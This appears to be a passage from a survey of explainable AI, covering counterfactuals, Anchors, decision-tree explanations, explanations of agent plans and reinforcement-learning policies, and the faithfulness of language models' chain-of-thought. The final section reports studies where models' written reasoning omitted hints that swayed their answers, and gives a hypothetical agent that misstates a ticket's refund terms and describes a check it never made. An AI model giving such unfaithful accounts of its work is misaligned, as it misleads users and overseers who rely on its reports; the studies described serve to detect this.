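The first measure gives a tie. The second favours changing the temperature, because 3 units is only a third of that sensor's range. The third favours changing pace and heart rate, because squaring penalises one large change more than two small ones. All three explanations would be accurate, but each would give the wearer a different impression of what mattered.

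Wachter and colleagues show how much this can matter, using a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each student, they asked what would have led to an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the answer was an exam score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have. This result used plain squared distance, with race restricted to the two values in the data. The search mainly changed the grade average because squared distance treated one grade point as equal to one exam point, although grades vary over a much narrower range.

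They recommend a different measure:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here xₖ is the value of variable k, and MADₖ is its median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person in the data is from the median. The formula gives less weight to a change if people commonly differ by that much, and using it tends to change few variables. With this measure, the student's grade average stayed at 2.7 and only the exam score changed, to 34.9.

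Counterfactuals are harder to use with images, because the smallest change that gives a new label is often too faint for people to see. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers look for such changes. If imperceptible changes to a photograph switched its label from "goat" to "sheep", they would provide a true counterfactual but explain nothing to the person looking at it. Wachter and colleagues conclude that an altered input has to be realistic as well as close to the original, and that counterfactuals for images would not be reliable explanations until researchers could describe what makes an image realistic.

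### Several counterfactuals at once

The closest counterfactual may be useless to the person who receives it, even though a slightly more distant one would help her. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for a set of them. Their method, DiCE, chooses k altered inputs c₁ to cₖ that minimise

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

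The first term penalises altered inputs that do not get the desired decision y. It drops to zero once the model gives that decision by a comfortable margin, so it does not push the search towards a far higher income than an applicant needs. The second term penalises distance from the actual input x. The third rewards variety through det(K), the determinant of a table K that compares every pair of altered inputs. Each cell of K contains 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and the determinant is larger when the altered inputs are less alike. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1.

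For two altered inputs, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + dist)², where dist is the distance between them. If we divide each of the detector's readings by its sensor's range, the explanations "temperature 5" and "pace 4 with heart rate 1" are 1.08 apart, which gives a determinant of 0.77. "Temperature 5" and "temperature 4" are only 0.11 apart, which gives 0.19. Two identical explanations give 0. DiCE would choose the first pair over the second, even though its explanations are on average slightly further from the wearer's actual readings.

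Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, credit, loans and bail. Nearly all its counterfactuals were distinct and changed the decision. On the bail data, none of the other methods could find more than six counterfactuals for anyone. Because DiCE's suggestions were more varied, they generally required larger changes than those of methods that only minimised distance.

### Rules that guarantee a decision

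A counterfactual describes what would change a decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look instead for conditions that keep it the same. An anchor is a short rule that the actual input x satisfies and for which

P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies the rule) ≥ τ

Here z is a randomly altered input, f is the model's decision, and τ is the required precision, set at 95 percent. For example, one model rated a film review as positive because the review contained "not" and "bad", and the model nearly always gave the same rating when other words changed.

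The search begins with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each stage, it tests candidate rules on altered inputs and keeps the ten that look most precise. It spends most of its tests on the candidates that are hardest to separate. If several rules reach the required precision, it returns the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of altered inputs the rule applies to.

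If all combinations of readings are equally likely, the main candidates for the detector are:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature above 5 | 92% | 50% |
| Temperature above 5 and pace at most 3 | 100% | 30% |
| Temperature above 5 and heart rate above 1 | 100% | 40% |

The first rule is not precise enough, and the third covers more cases than the second, so the search should return the third. This rule is always right, but it includes heart rate, which the detector never used in this decision, and leaves out pace, which it checked first. Heart rate got a small positive Shapley value for a similar reason. The rule applies more often than the path the device followed, so it is more useful to a wearer who wants to predict the device's reports, though an engineer looking for a bug would want the path.

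Ribeiro and colleagues had 26 students predict what several models would do, and allowed them to decline if they weren't confident. For a model that answered questions about a picture, 93 percent of the predictions students made after seeing one anchor were right, compared with 57.5 percent after one LIME explanation. But students made predictions for only 32 percent of the questions after seeing an anchor, compared with 72 percent after a LIME explanation. The main benefit of anchors seems to be that people can tell when a rule doesn't apply.

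Anchors are less useful for close decisions. A model gave one man a 57 percent chance of earning more than $50,000, and almost any change to his details would have reversed its prediction. His anchor listed nine of the twelve facts about him, so it would apply to hardly anyone else. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the method must divide continuous quantities into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds. If the ranges for temperature broke at 7 instead of 5, the detector's anchor would be "above 7", and the wearer would not learn that 6 is also enough.

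### Shortening a long trace

The path through the detector has two tests, but a large tree may apply dozens before reaching a decision. MYCIN kept each explanation short by giving only part of its reasoning in answer to each question. When a doctor asked whether it had found out about a patient's blood count, it replied that only one rule needed the blood count and that this rule had not succeeded. The doctor had to ask several more questions to learn that the rule was for ruling out contamination, and that MYCIN had never needed to consider contamination because it had not concluded that the relevant kind of organism might be present.

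Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that a path through a decision tree can contain any number of conditions that aren't needed to guarantee the result, even in the smallest tree that makes the same decisions. They also found such conditions in trees from textbooks and in trees that several learning programs produced.

Suppose a bank's decision tree first tests whether an applicant has a job. It then refuses anyone with debts above $20,000, with or without a job, and applies a savings test only to people with no job and smaller debts. An applicant with a job and large debts would get the explanation "because you have a job and your debts are above $20,000". The first half correctly reports a test the tree applied, but it makes having a job sound like a reason for the refusal.

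*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives a simple test for such conditions. A condition can be removed if the remaining ones still contradict every path to a different result. Every path to a loan requires debts of at most $20,000, so the condition about the job can be removed. Both conditions in the detector's trace are needed. Without the one about pace, for example, the readings could follow the path for fast movers with a heart rate of 1.

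The test is quick even for large trees, so there is little reason to give an applicant the redundant version. But the shortened explanation is not a record of what the program did, and an investigator who needs that record should get the full path. The method also can't shorten the explanation if a decision really depends on 30 conditions. In that case, a counterfactual that mentions only one or two may be the most an ordinary user can take in.

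### Choosing the contrast

The detector can report only "exercising" or "not exercising", so asking why it reported one means asking why it didn't report the other. Someone who asks why a classifier labelled a photograph "goat" might have a sheep, a dog or a deer in mind, and each calls for a different answer. Horns may explain why the label isn't "dog", but they don't explain why it isn't "deer". When MYCIN's developers looked at its poor answers, they found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the doctor knew and what had come up earlier.

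MYCIN's partial solution was to restate each WHY as a full question before answering, so the doctor could see how the program had interpreted it. It could not use the rest of the conversation to work out what she meant. It interpreted questions in ordinary English using a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns.

A better solution is to let the person name the alternative, as the user does when she asks Miller's arthropod program why its label is not "beetle". The counterfactual search allows this, since y′ can be any output the model can give. If she doesn't name one, the system could compare its answer with the runner-up and tell her so. Language models have made this easier, because an agent can now ask her which alternative she expected. The agent would still have to run the search on the model that made the decision, since a language model could easily write a plausible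 contrast without consulting that model.

### Changes a person cannot make

In one of Mothilal and colleagues' examples, a model predicted that a single 22-year-old woman with a service job would earn $50,000 or less. DiCE found that the model would have predicted a higher income if she had been a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. This correctly describes the model but is useless as advice, because she can't change her age.

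DiCE lets users specify which variables may change, set limits such as a maximum income, and give some changes more weight than others. The weights matter because DiCE's standard distance treats all changes of category as equally large, so getting a doctorate counts as no bigger a change than moving to a different kind of employer. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) builds on DiCE by using expert knowledge. That could save users from writing their own restrictions, though an expert is unlikely to know what is feasible for a particular applicant.

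Restricting the search can hide useful evidence, because the impossible changes are sometimes the most revealing. In the bail data, DiCE found that one person would have got bail if he or she had been white. In the law school data, the counterfactuals for both of the black students in Wachter and colleagues' table included being white. A company that holds race constant during the search will never see such evidence. A model may also use race even when an explanation doesn't mention it. With the recommended distance, none of the explanations for three white students mentioned race, although they came from the same network.

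So it makes sense to run the search twice. An applicant who wants to know what to do next needs the restricted version, while an auditor needs the unrestricted one. An applicant who thinks the decision was unfair may need both. The EU's AI Act includes a duty to explain the main elements of certain high-risk decisions to the people they affect, and Sovrano and colleagues read this as a way to help people contest them. A list of feasible changes would not help with that if the grounds for complaint were among the changes the company had excluded.

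### Equally good counterfactuals

When two changes are equally small, as with the detector's two changes of 3 units, the search has no principled way to choose between them and may return whichever it finds first. DiCE and Anchors both make random choices, which is partly why Sovrano and colleagues rate their stability at 1 out of 5, the same as LIME's. Two applicants with nearly identical forms could receive quite different advice, and so could one applicant who asked twice.

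Fixing the random choices would make the answer repeatable but no less arbitrary. Showing several counterfactuals is better because the person can choose for herself, but a table of five altered applicants is hard to read. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) proposes that DiCE generate the set and a language model explain it. For instance, it might point out that more education appears in four of the five cases. The language model could also introduce errors, such as describing a change that DiCE never found, so the system should run any recommended change through the original model before showing it to the user.

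### Changing the input and changing the world

The wearer could get the detector to report "not exercising" by holding an ice pack against the temperature sensor. This would satisfy the counterfactual, but she would still be lifting weights. She could hardly produce the other counterfactual, a pace of 4 and a heart rate of 1, by her own effort, because moving faster would normally raise her heart rate. She might get it by riding a bus.

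Counterfactual searches ignore such connections because they change a model's inputs and observe its output. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) stresses that DiCE and similar methods work on the trained model and don't represent the real-world process that produced its training data. This can go wrong in two ways.

An accurate how-to explanation can still fail, because it holds only if the other inputs stay the same, and changing one input can change others. A refused applicant who learns that she needs another $10,000 of income might take a better-paid job. Her form would then show two months with her employer instead of six years, and the model might refuse her again.

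The other problem is that the model's output may not be what the person cares about. A loan applicant usually does care about it, because the model's decision determines whether she gets the money. But several of DiCE's counterfactuals for the woman with the service job included getting married. Marriage would raise the model's prediction because married people in the data earned more, but it would not necessarily raise her income. Wachter and colleagues' explanations of a diabetes model have the same problem. They give the insulin level at which a patient would have had a certain risk score, but a drug that produced that level would not necessarily change her actual risk by the same amount.

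Wachter and colleagues defend leaving causes out of counterfactual explanations. One use of a counterfactual is to check the data for mistakes, and a mistake in one entry need not affect the others. If an applicant reads that she would have got the loan with an income of $40,000, but she earns $45,000, she can challenge the error without any theory of how incomes change. They also argue that an accurate causal model is hard to build and harder to explain to the public, though they accept that doctors choosing a treatment might need one.

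This is convincing for someone who wants to challenge a decision, but much less so for someone who wants advice. As a compromise, Mothilal and colleagues propose discarding counterfactuals that break known causal rules, such as one that gives a person another degree and makes her younger. This removes impossible combinations, but it doesn't predict what else will change for an applicant who switches jobs. In 2026, Sovrano and colleagues still listed the assumption that inputs can change independently as a weakness of counterfactual methods.

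Even with a perfect causal model, an applicant could follow the explanation and still be rejected because the lender had changed its model. DiCE assumes that the lender's model stays the same, but she may need two years to save the amount specified in the explanation. The lender could deal with this by promising to approve her if she makes the stated change within a set time, even if its new model would reject her.

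## Explaining goals, plans and behaviour over time

The exercise detector and the loan model each make a single decision. A delivery robot makes hundreds on one trip, and some look wrong on their own. Suppose it turns away from the office where it should be taking a parcel. A feature attribution might show that its battery level affected the turn, and a counterfactual might show that it would have driven on with a fuller battery. Both could be accurate, but neither would show that the robot is going to recharge and then deliver the parcel.

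A proper explanation of the robot's turn has to include its goal and the rest of its plan. People who work near the robot may also want to know how it usually behaves, so that they can keep out of its way in future. An engineer may find that each turn was reasonable given the robot's position at the time, but that together the turns took it round the building twice.

### What reviews of explainable agents found

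*Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) points out that people tend to explain a robot's actions as they would a person's, by guessing what it believes and wants. If the robot gives no explanation, they make one up, and it may be wrong. The review covers 62 papers from the decade to 2018 about agents and robots that explain their behaviour. Most of this research was at an early stage. In 39 of the papers, the explanations were not based on any theory from psychology or the social sciences. Thirty-two percent of the papers included no evaluation, and many of the user studies in the rest used fairly simple scenarios. Only 16 percent adapted explanations to the person receiving them.

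*Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2023) divides agents by how they choose actions. Deliberative agents keep a model of the world and use it to plan. Reactive agents respond to each situation as it arises, without such a model. Hybrid agents do some of both.

A deliberative agent can cite its goals and plans in its explanations, and it can also recognise when it should give one. The review describes a proposal by Gervasio and colleagues in which an agent that is about to depart from its past behaviour explains itself before anyone asks. However, people often had to write the knowledge behind such explanations by hand, or the agent had to keep logs of its internal states. Sado and colleagues found no research on how to manage the storage of these logs.

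Many reactive agents use reinforcement learning. They may learn that one action is better than another without recording why, which leaves them with no reasons to report afterwards.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers only these learning agents. It includes more than 250 papers, of which 238 are directly about explaining such agents or making them easier to understand. Only 55 of the 238 (23 percent) include a user study of their method, compared with 59 percent of the papers that Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed. That earlier review included only systems that communicate explanations to somebody, so the comparison is a little unfair. But the low share of user studies means that most claims about which of these methods people find helpful are still untested.

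### Beliefs, goals and preferences

Many deliberative agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design. The agent stores what it takes to be true (beliefs), the goals it could pursue (desires) and the plans it has committed to (intentions). People explain each other's actions in much the same terms, so a program can produce a natural-sounding explanation by looking up what the agent had stored when it acted. Choosing what to include is difficult because most of what the agent believed at the time will be irrelevant.

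Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives a method for choosing. It uses the agent's goal-plan tree, which shows how each goal breaks down into smaller goals and actions, and which conditions each option requires. In the main example, an agent wants coffee and has three options:

- Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's.
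- Coffee from Ann's office is free and decent, but Ann has to be there.
- Shop coffee is good but costs money.

The agent picks up its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Ann is out, a colleague's card is available and the agent has money. If someone asks why it picked up its own card, the full explanation contains six factors:

- It wanted to get kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
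- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The program finds the goal by moving up the tree from the action. It leaves out "get coffee" because "get kitchen coffee" is more informative. It then collects the conditions that made the action possible and those that ruled out other options. If another option was available, the program reports the agent's preference.

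If the person asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the program finds the point in the tree where these two actions separate and drops whatever they have in common. Ann's absence and the price of shop coffee are irrelevant to the choice of card, so the only remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. Winikoff also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once full explanations had more than about ten factors, the typical contrastive explanation hardly grew.

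### Testing the shorter explanations on people

Winikoff then showed people six scenarios, three with a robot making pancakes and three with a rescue drone. Each participant saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Winikoff removed responses from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104 of the 161 responses.

People who saw contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than people who saw full explanations. On a five-point scale, their median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 and 3.17. But they did not rate their explanations as better or closer to the right level of detail. When participants compared the two kinds directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest.

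Surprisingly, trust in the group with no explanations did not differ significantly from trust in either other group, and in two scenarios its members were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read a full explanation. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce confidence. The wording may also have contributed, because in two scenarios the full explanation gave the drone's task as guiding a rescuer when it was delivering supplies. All six actions were sensible, so the study cannot show whether either kind of explanation helps people notice a mistake.

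The scenarios in which people preferred full explanations show how a contrastive explanation can go wrong. In one, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula and explained, "I did this because I have a spatula." This explains why it didn't toss the pancake in the air, but someone wondering why it flipped the pancake at that moment would need to know that the first side was ready, which the program had left out. In the other, the drone flew towards a charging station and explained that it was not there yet. The program had compared flying to the station with charging on the spot. Both make sense only if the battery is low, so the program left the low battery out of its explanation, though that is probably what most people would have wanted to hear. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative themselves.

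### Goals that the agent does not have

Explanations of this kind can be faithful only if the agent uses the beliefs and goals they mention. A BDI agent does, because its developers wrote them into it. But even a BDI agent can explain why "it preferred its own card" only if its developers also recorded what makes one option better than another.

A trained neural network usually has no list of goals to look up, but people can build a system that describes its behaviour as if it had one. Sado and colleagues discuss a method by Ehsan and colleagues for an agent that plays the video game Frogger. The researchers recorded people explaining their decisions as they played, then trained a second network to produce similar remarks about the agent's moves. These remarks resemble what a person might have said after making the same move, so they can sound plausible without reflecting how the agent chose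 it.

Attributing a goal to such an agent may still help people predict its behaviour. Suppose a robot has learned by trial and error to fetch coffee from a machine that was always in the kitchen. "It wants coffee" and "it goes to the kitchen" both fit everything it has done. If someone moves the machine into the hall, the first description predicts that the robot will stop there, and the second that it will drive past. Anyone relying on the goal should run tests like this. Winikoff mentions a method by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues that assigns beliefs and intentions to agents by observing them. Its explanations are post-hoc, so they need the same kind of testing.

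### Correcting a person's picture of the situation

A person may know an agent's goal and still not see why it chose its plan, because she is missing a fact. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent then explain its plan by correcting her picture of the situation until the plan makes sense to her.

The method works with two models. Each is a list of statements about the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. One is the robot's own model, Mᴿ. The other, Mᴴ, is what the robot believes the person thinks. The robot looks for a corrected version of her model, M, that solves

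minimise |M Δ Mᴴ|, subject to C(π, M) = C*(M)

The other symbols have the following meanings:

- M Δ Mᴴ is the set of statements on which M and Mᴴ differ, and the vertical bars count them.
- π is the robot's plan.
- C(π, M) is what the plan would cost if M were true.
- C*(M) is the cost of the best possible plan if M were true.

The corrections can only come from points on which Mᴿ and Mᴴ disagree. The condition ensures that no other plan looks better to the person after the corrections, and the minimum keeps the explanation short. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) likewise defines an explanation as an update to the person's model that makes the robot's best plan the best plan in that model too.

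Suppose a robot is carrying a parcel from a storeroom to an office. The corridor between them takes 20 seconds, and a detour through the lobby takes 50. Cleaners have closed the corridor. The robot knows this, but the woman waiting for the parcel does not. She also doesn't know that a lift on another floor has broken down. In her model the corridor is still the fastest route, so the robot appears to be wasting time by taking the detour. If it tells her that the corridor is closed, the detour becomes the best plan in her model. That correction is enough, so the robot has no reason to mention the lift.

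Now add a route across a courtyard that would take 35 seconds. The courtyard door is locked, but she thinks it is open.

| What the robot tells her | Best route in her corrected model | Does the detour look best? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Corridor, 20 seconds | No |
| The corridor is closed | Courtyard, 35 seconds | No |
| The courtyard door is locked | Corridor, 20 seconds | No |
| Both | Detour, 50 seconds | Yes |

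The smallest explanation now contains two facts. If the robot mentioned only the corridor, she would reasonably ask why it hadn't crossed the courtyard.

A plan can also need explaining because it is better than the person expected. Suppose the robot uses a new door she doesn't know about and arrives in 15 seconds. Telling her about the door shows the plan is possible, but may not show it is the best one. If she wrongly thinks the room behind the door is open too, she might now expect a 10-second route. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore require the plan to be optimal in her corrected model in both kinds of case.

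The shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose she wrongly believes that the courtyard door never opens for robots, and doesn't know that the courtyard has flooded. Hearing about the corridor would be enough for her to accept the detour. But if she later learned that the door does open for robots, the courtyard would look better again. A monotonic explanation includes every fact needed to keep the plan looking best, whatever else she learns from the robot's model. Here the robot would mention the flood at the start. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) credits the original work with methods for finding both shortest and monotonic explanations.

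### When reconciliation fails

The method needs to know what the person believes, and the original version assumes this knowledge is available. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), an empirical follow-up with the same main title, acknowledges that people's models of a task are hard to obtain and that a system has to learn them. If the robot wrongly assumes she has heard about the cleaners, it will conclude there is nothing to explain. Saulières describes a later version that can handle an uncertain model of the user or several users at once.

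Chakraborti and colleagues also assumed that the person is as good as the planner at finding the best plan. This is reasonable when choosing between three routes on a map, but much less so for a hospital ward's monthly timetable, where someone could know every relevant fact and still not see that the timetable is the best one available. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) treats people's limited ability to work out consequences as a separate cause of confusion from missing facts.

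Requiring the best plan causes difficulties for the agent as well. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* questions whether explanations need the best plan. It deals with systems that combine separate steps with continuously changing quantities, such as the charge in a robot's battery, which falls as the robot moves. No algorithm can find the best plan in every case for these systems. An agent that has settled for a good plan could still explain why it is better than the one the person had in mind, which is often all the person wants to know.

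The formula also assumes that the robot's model is correct. If the cleaners have left and the corridor is open again, the robot will replace the woman's true belief with a false one, and its detour will look sensible to her. An explanation like this should therefore include where the fact came from and how old it is. If the robot says "The corridor was closed when I passed it an hour ago", she has a chance to correct it.

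*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* reports that participants in studies using maps of a planning problem understood these explanations and considered them necessary. This is encouraging, but routes on a map are among the easiest plans to check by eye.

A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by following the plan people expect, even if that plan is somewhat worse. The 2018 study calls this explicable planning. It makes sense if the expected route takes a few seconds longer, but not if it is closed.

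### Running the planner again

An agent can explain a plan without any model of the person by showing what would have happened if it had planned differently. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, do this for a program that schedules nurses. Their "policies" are rules the agent should follow, whereas in reinforcement learning a policy is the agent's whole way of choosing actions. The program has twenty rules, and breaking one adds a penalty to the schedule. The penalty is 5 points plus the number of missing nurses for understaffing a shift, and 3 points for ignoring a nurse's preference.

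Suppose a manager asks why a nurse, Zelda, has Saturday 3 February off. The program adds a constraint that she must work that day, runs the scheduler again and looks for penalties in the new schedule. It finds a 3-point penalty, because Zelda prefers her weekly days off to start on a Saturday. It reports this preference as the reason.

The method is less reliable when the scheduler can't finish its search. Another question was why a nurse called Howard did not have the day shift on 8 February. With Howard on that shift, the scheduler could not establish which schedule was best, so the program stopped it and used the latest schedule found. In that schedule, another nurse, Yanni, lost her preferred day shift. The explanation was that "all possible schedules would violate policies" if Howard had the shift, and that other schedules might violate different ones. But the search had not ruled out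 a schedule that violated none, so it would have been accurate to call this one "the best alternative found in the time available".

Merhout and Inclezan showed these two explanations to 12 people. For each explanation, nine people said that it made sense without rereading. Three wanted more information about Zelda's schedule and five about Howard's. The sample is too small to show that one explanation is better than the other. The researchers also asked only for people's impressions, so the results don't show whether anyone could have used the explanations to spot a bad schedule.

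### Explaining a learned policy

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has a policy, a learned rule for picking an action in each situation, but it may have no plan. In a survey, Saulières classifies explanations of such agents by their target, which can be the whole policy, a particular sequence of behaviour or a single action. Saulières counts 176 works on policies, 90 on actions and only 13 on sequences, with some works counted more than once.

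Half of the works on policies (88) make the policy readable, most often as a decision tree. In 54 of these, the agent learns a readable policy from the start. In the other 34, researchers train a second, readable policy to imitate an agent whose own policy is unreadable. The imitation can choose differently from the agent, so researchers have to measure how often the two agree.

Some methods let people ask about a policy in words. Hayes and Shah developed one for robots, which Sado and colleagues describe. If a worker asks, "When do you inspect a part?", the program:

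1. matches the question to a template;
2. finds the recorded situations in which the robot inspected a part;
3. searches for a short combination of prepared yes-or-no descriptions, such as "a part is on the belt", that covers those situations;
4. turns the combination into a sentence.

The answer is a global explanation, and it can reveal a faulty habit that no single action would. But the program can only use descriptions that somebody has prepared. If the robot is responding to a shadow on the belt and nobody has prepared a description of shadows, the program will give the nearest description it has.

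### Showing the situations that matter most

Readable policies can still be very long, and most of what an agent does is routine. A policy summary shows a few short clips of the agent in action instead. HIGHLIGHTS, a method by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, picks clips in which the choice of action matters most. It uses the agent's Q-values. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on. A simple measure of importance is the gap between the best and worst actions:

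importance(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose a delivery robot in an empty hall gives a value of 10 to driving forward and 9 to turning left or right. The gap between the best and worst actions is 1, so the choice makes almost no difference. At the top of a staircase, it gives 8 to turning back, 7 to waiting and −50 to driving forward. The gap is now 58, so the staircase belongs in the summary. HIGHLIGHTS adds the moments before and after each important situation so that viewers can follow what is happening. If the robot passes ten similar staircases, they could fill the whole summary, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV looks for more varied clips.

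These summaries are poorly suited to finding faults because the importance scores come from the agent's own estimates. If the robot has never learned that stairs are dangerous, it might value driving forward at 9, and the gap would shrink to 2. The summary would then leave out the staircase, which a safety inspector most needs to see. An inspector should add situations that people consider dangerous, whatever the agent's scores. The clips also show what the agent did but not why, so a viewer who sees the robot turn back may wrongly conclude that it recognises stairs, when it is avoiding the yellow tape in front of them.

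### Explaining a stretch of behaviour

The 13 works on sequences are closest to what an engineer needs to investigate a particular trip. Saulières suspects there are so few because the field took its methods from research on classifiers, which explains either one decision or the whole model.

Six of them compare what the agent did with a sequence in which one or more actions were different. In a method by Alabdulkarim and Riedl, the user proposes an action, the program simulates the agent taking it and then following its usual policy, and the explanation compares the rewards. This answers a question such as "Why didn't you cross the courtyard?" with the likely results of crossing it. The comparison may be unfair if the robot never practised in courtyards, because it might drive badly there in the simulation and make the route look worse than it would be for a robot that had practised.

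Another four look for the parts of a sequence that mattered most. One of these, EDGE, learns to predict an agent's final reward and marks the moments that most affect the prediction. In a lost game of Pong, it can mark the moments that contributed most to predicting the defeat. These moments are a good place for an engineer to start, although they may not have caused the defeat.

### Splitting the reward into parts

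Most of the 90 works on single actions use feature importance, including saliency maps and Shapley values, and share the weaknesses those methods have with any model. About a third explain an action by the consequences the agent expects. Reward decomposition is the most common method in the works that express these consequences as a reward.

Suppose a robot has to choose between two routes. Its designers penalise it for time and for risk, and it expects the following totals for the rest of the trip:

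| | Time | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | −6 | −1 | −7 |
| Route B | −4 | −5 | −9 |
| A minus B | −2 | +4 | +2 |

An ordinary learning agent would store only the totals. They show that A is better by 2, but nobody could work out from −7 and −9 that A is the slower route. With reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward, and these add up to the total:

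Q(s, a) = Q_time(s, a) + Q_risk(s, a)

Each part must assume that the agent will follow the same policy afterwards, or the parts would not sum to the total. The bottom row of the table is the explanation. Route A scores 2 lower on time but 4 higher on safety, so its total is higher. Researchers call a comparison like this a reward difference explanation (RDX).

With many types of reward, the list becomes hard to read. A minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) keeps only the advantages needed to outweigh the disadvantages. If route A were also better by 1 for energy and by 1 for noise, its gain of 4 for safety would still outweigh its loss of 2 without them, so the explanation would leave out energy and noise. Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed this method and tried it on a simulated moon lander, with separate rewards for fuel, crashing and landing safely.

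Reward decomposition has a big advantage over the invented remarks about Frogger, because it reports the numbers the agent uses to choose. But it requires a reward that splits into parts people understand, and a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing can't be split. The numbers are also only expectations. Route B may be less risky than the robot has learned to expect, and the table doesn't explain why that risk is −5.

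The designers choose names such as "risk", which can suggest a broader goal than the agent has. If the penalty applies only when the robot bumps into something, a route that frightens people without touching them would count as having no risk. The designers also decide how much risk counts against time. If they halved the weight of risk and the expected events stayed the same, both routes would score −6.5. With any lower weight, the robot would choose route B. "A is safer by more than it is slower" therefore accurately explains the robot's choice, but someone who disagrees with that choice should ask the designers how they set the weights.

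## Explaining what a language-model agent did

Suppose a woman asks a language-model agent to book her a refundable morning flight to Lisbon for under $200. The agent searches for flights, books one for $160 and tells her the ticket is refundable. When her plans change, the airline refuses to refund her, and she wants to know why the agent booked that ticket.

A robot trained with reward decomposition could show her separate values for price and refund terms. This agent stores no such values, but it has produced a lot of text. She could read the reasoning the model wrote before it acted, or ask the agent now to explain what it did. Another program could also build an explanation from the execution trace, the log of the agent's actions, tool calls and observations. These sources may disagree. For example, the reasoning might mention only the price, while the agent's new explanation includes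 a check of the refund terms that does not appear in the trace.

### Reasoning written before acting

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This often improves the answer. The text can omit something in the input that affected the decision, even though it reads like a record of how the model decided.

Researchers often test for this by planting a hint. *CRoS* (2026) describes one version:

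1. Collect open-ended questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Add a hint to each that suggests a wrong answer, and ask again.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer.
4. Have another language model check whether the reasoning in these cases acknowledges the hint's influence.

The score is the share of answers changed by a hint for which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. If hints change a model's answer to 50 of 200 questions, and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 50, the score is 20 percent. The other 150 questions don't count because the hints didn't change the answers.

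With four answer options, a model that switched answers at random would pick the hinted one a third of the time, and its reasoning could then honestly omit the hint. Such coincidences are rare with open-ended questions. The judge also has to distinguish reasoning that only mentions a hint from reasoning that identifies it as an influence on the answer.

In early tests, models' written reasoning often left out what had influenced their answers. In 2023, a team led by Miles Turpin reordered the answer options in a model's worked examples so that the right answer was always A. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose A on new questions and never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. When A was wrong, they still argued for it in detail, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six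 kinds of hint on newer models trained to reason at length. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that these models acknowledged the hints less than 20 percent of the time.

Those models are now old, and a single rate may not describe a newer model well. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the result depends on where and how the cue reaches the model. Researchers also design the test in different ways. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) added a hesitant suggestion of the right answer to questions the model had got wrong, and kept the cases where the model then answered correctly without mentioning it. It discarded only three cases because the model had openly deferred to the suggestion.

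A low score shows that the reasoning leaves out something that mattered, but the steps it includes may still be true. If the booking agent wrote that it chose the flight because $160 was within the budget, this may well be true, even if the airline's position at the top of the search results also influenced the choice. The passenger just can't conclude that search position had no effect because the agent didn't mention it.

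### Whether the model needs its reasoning

Other tests change the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes too. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or removed steps from it. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the missing text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors to see whether the model follows them. In the Lisbon case, a researcher could change "$160" to "$260" in the agent's reasoning just before it books. If the agent relies on the text, it should look for a cheaper flight. If it books anyway, it must be getting the price from somewhere else, such as the original search results.

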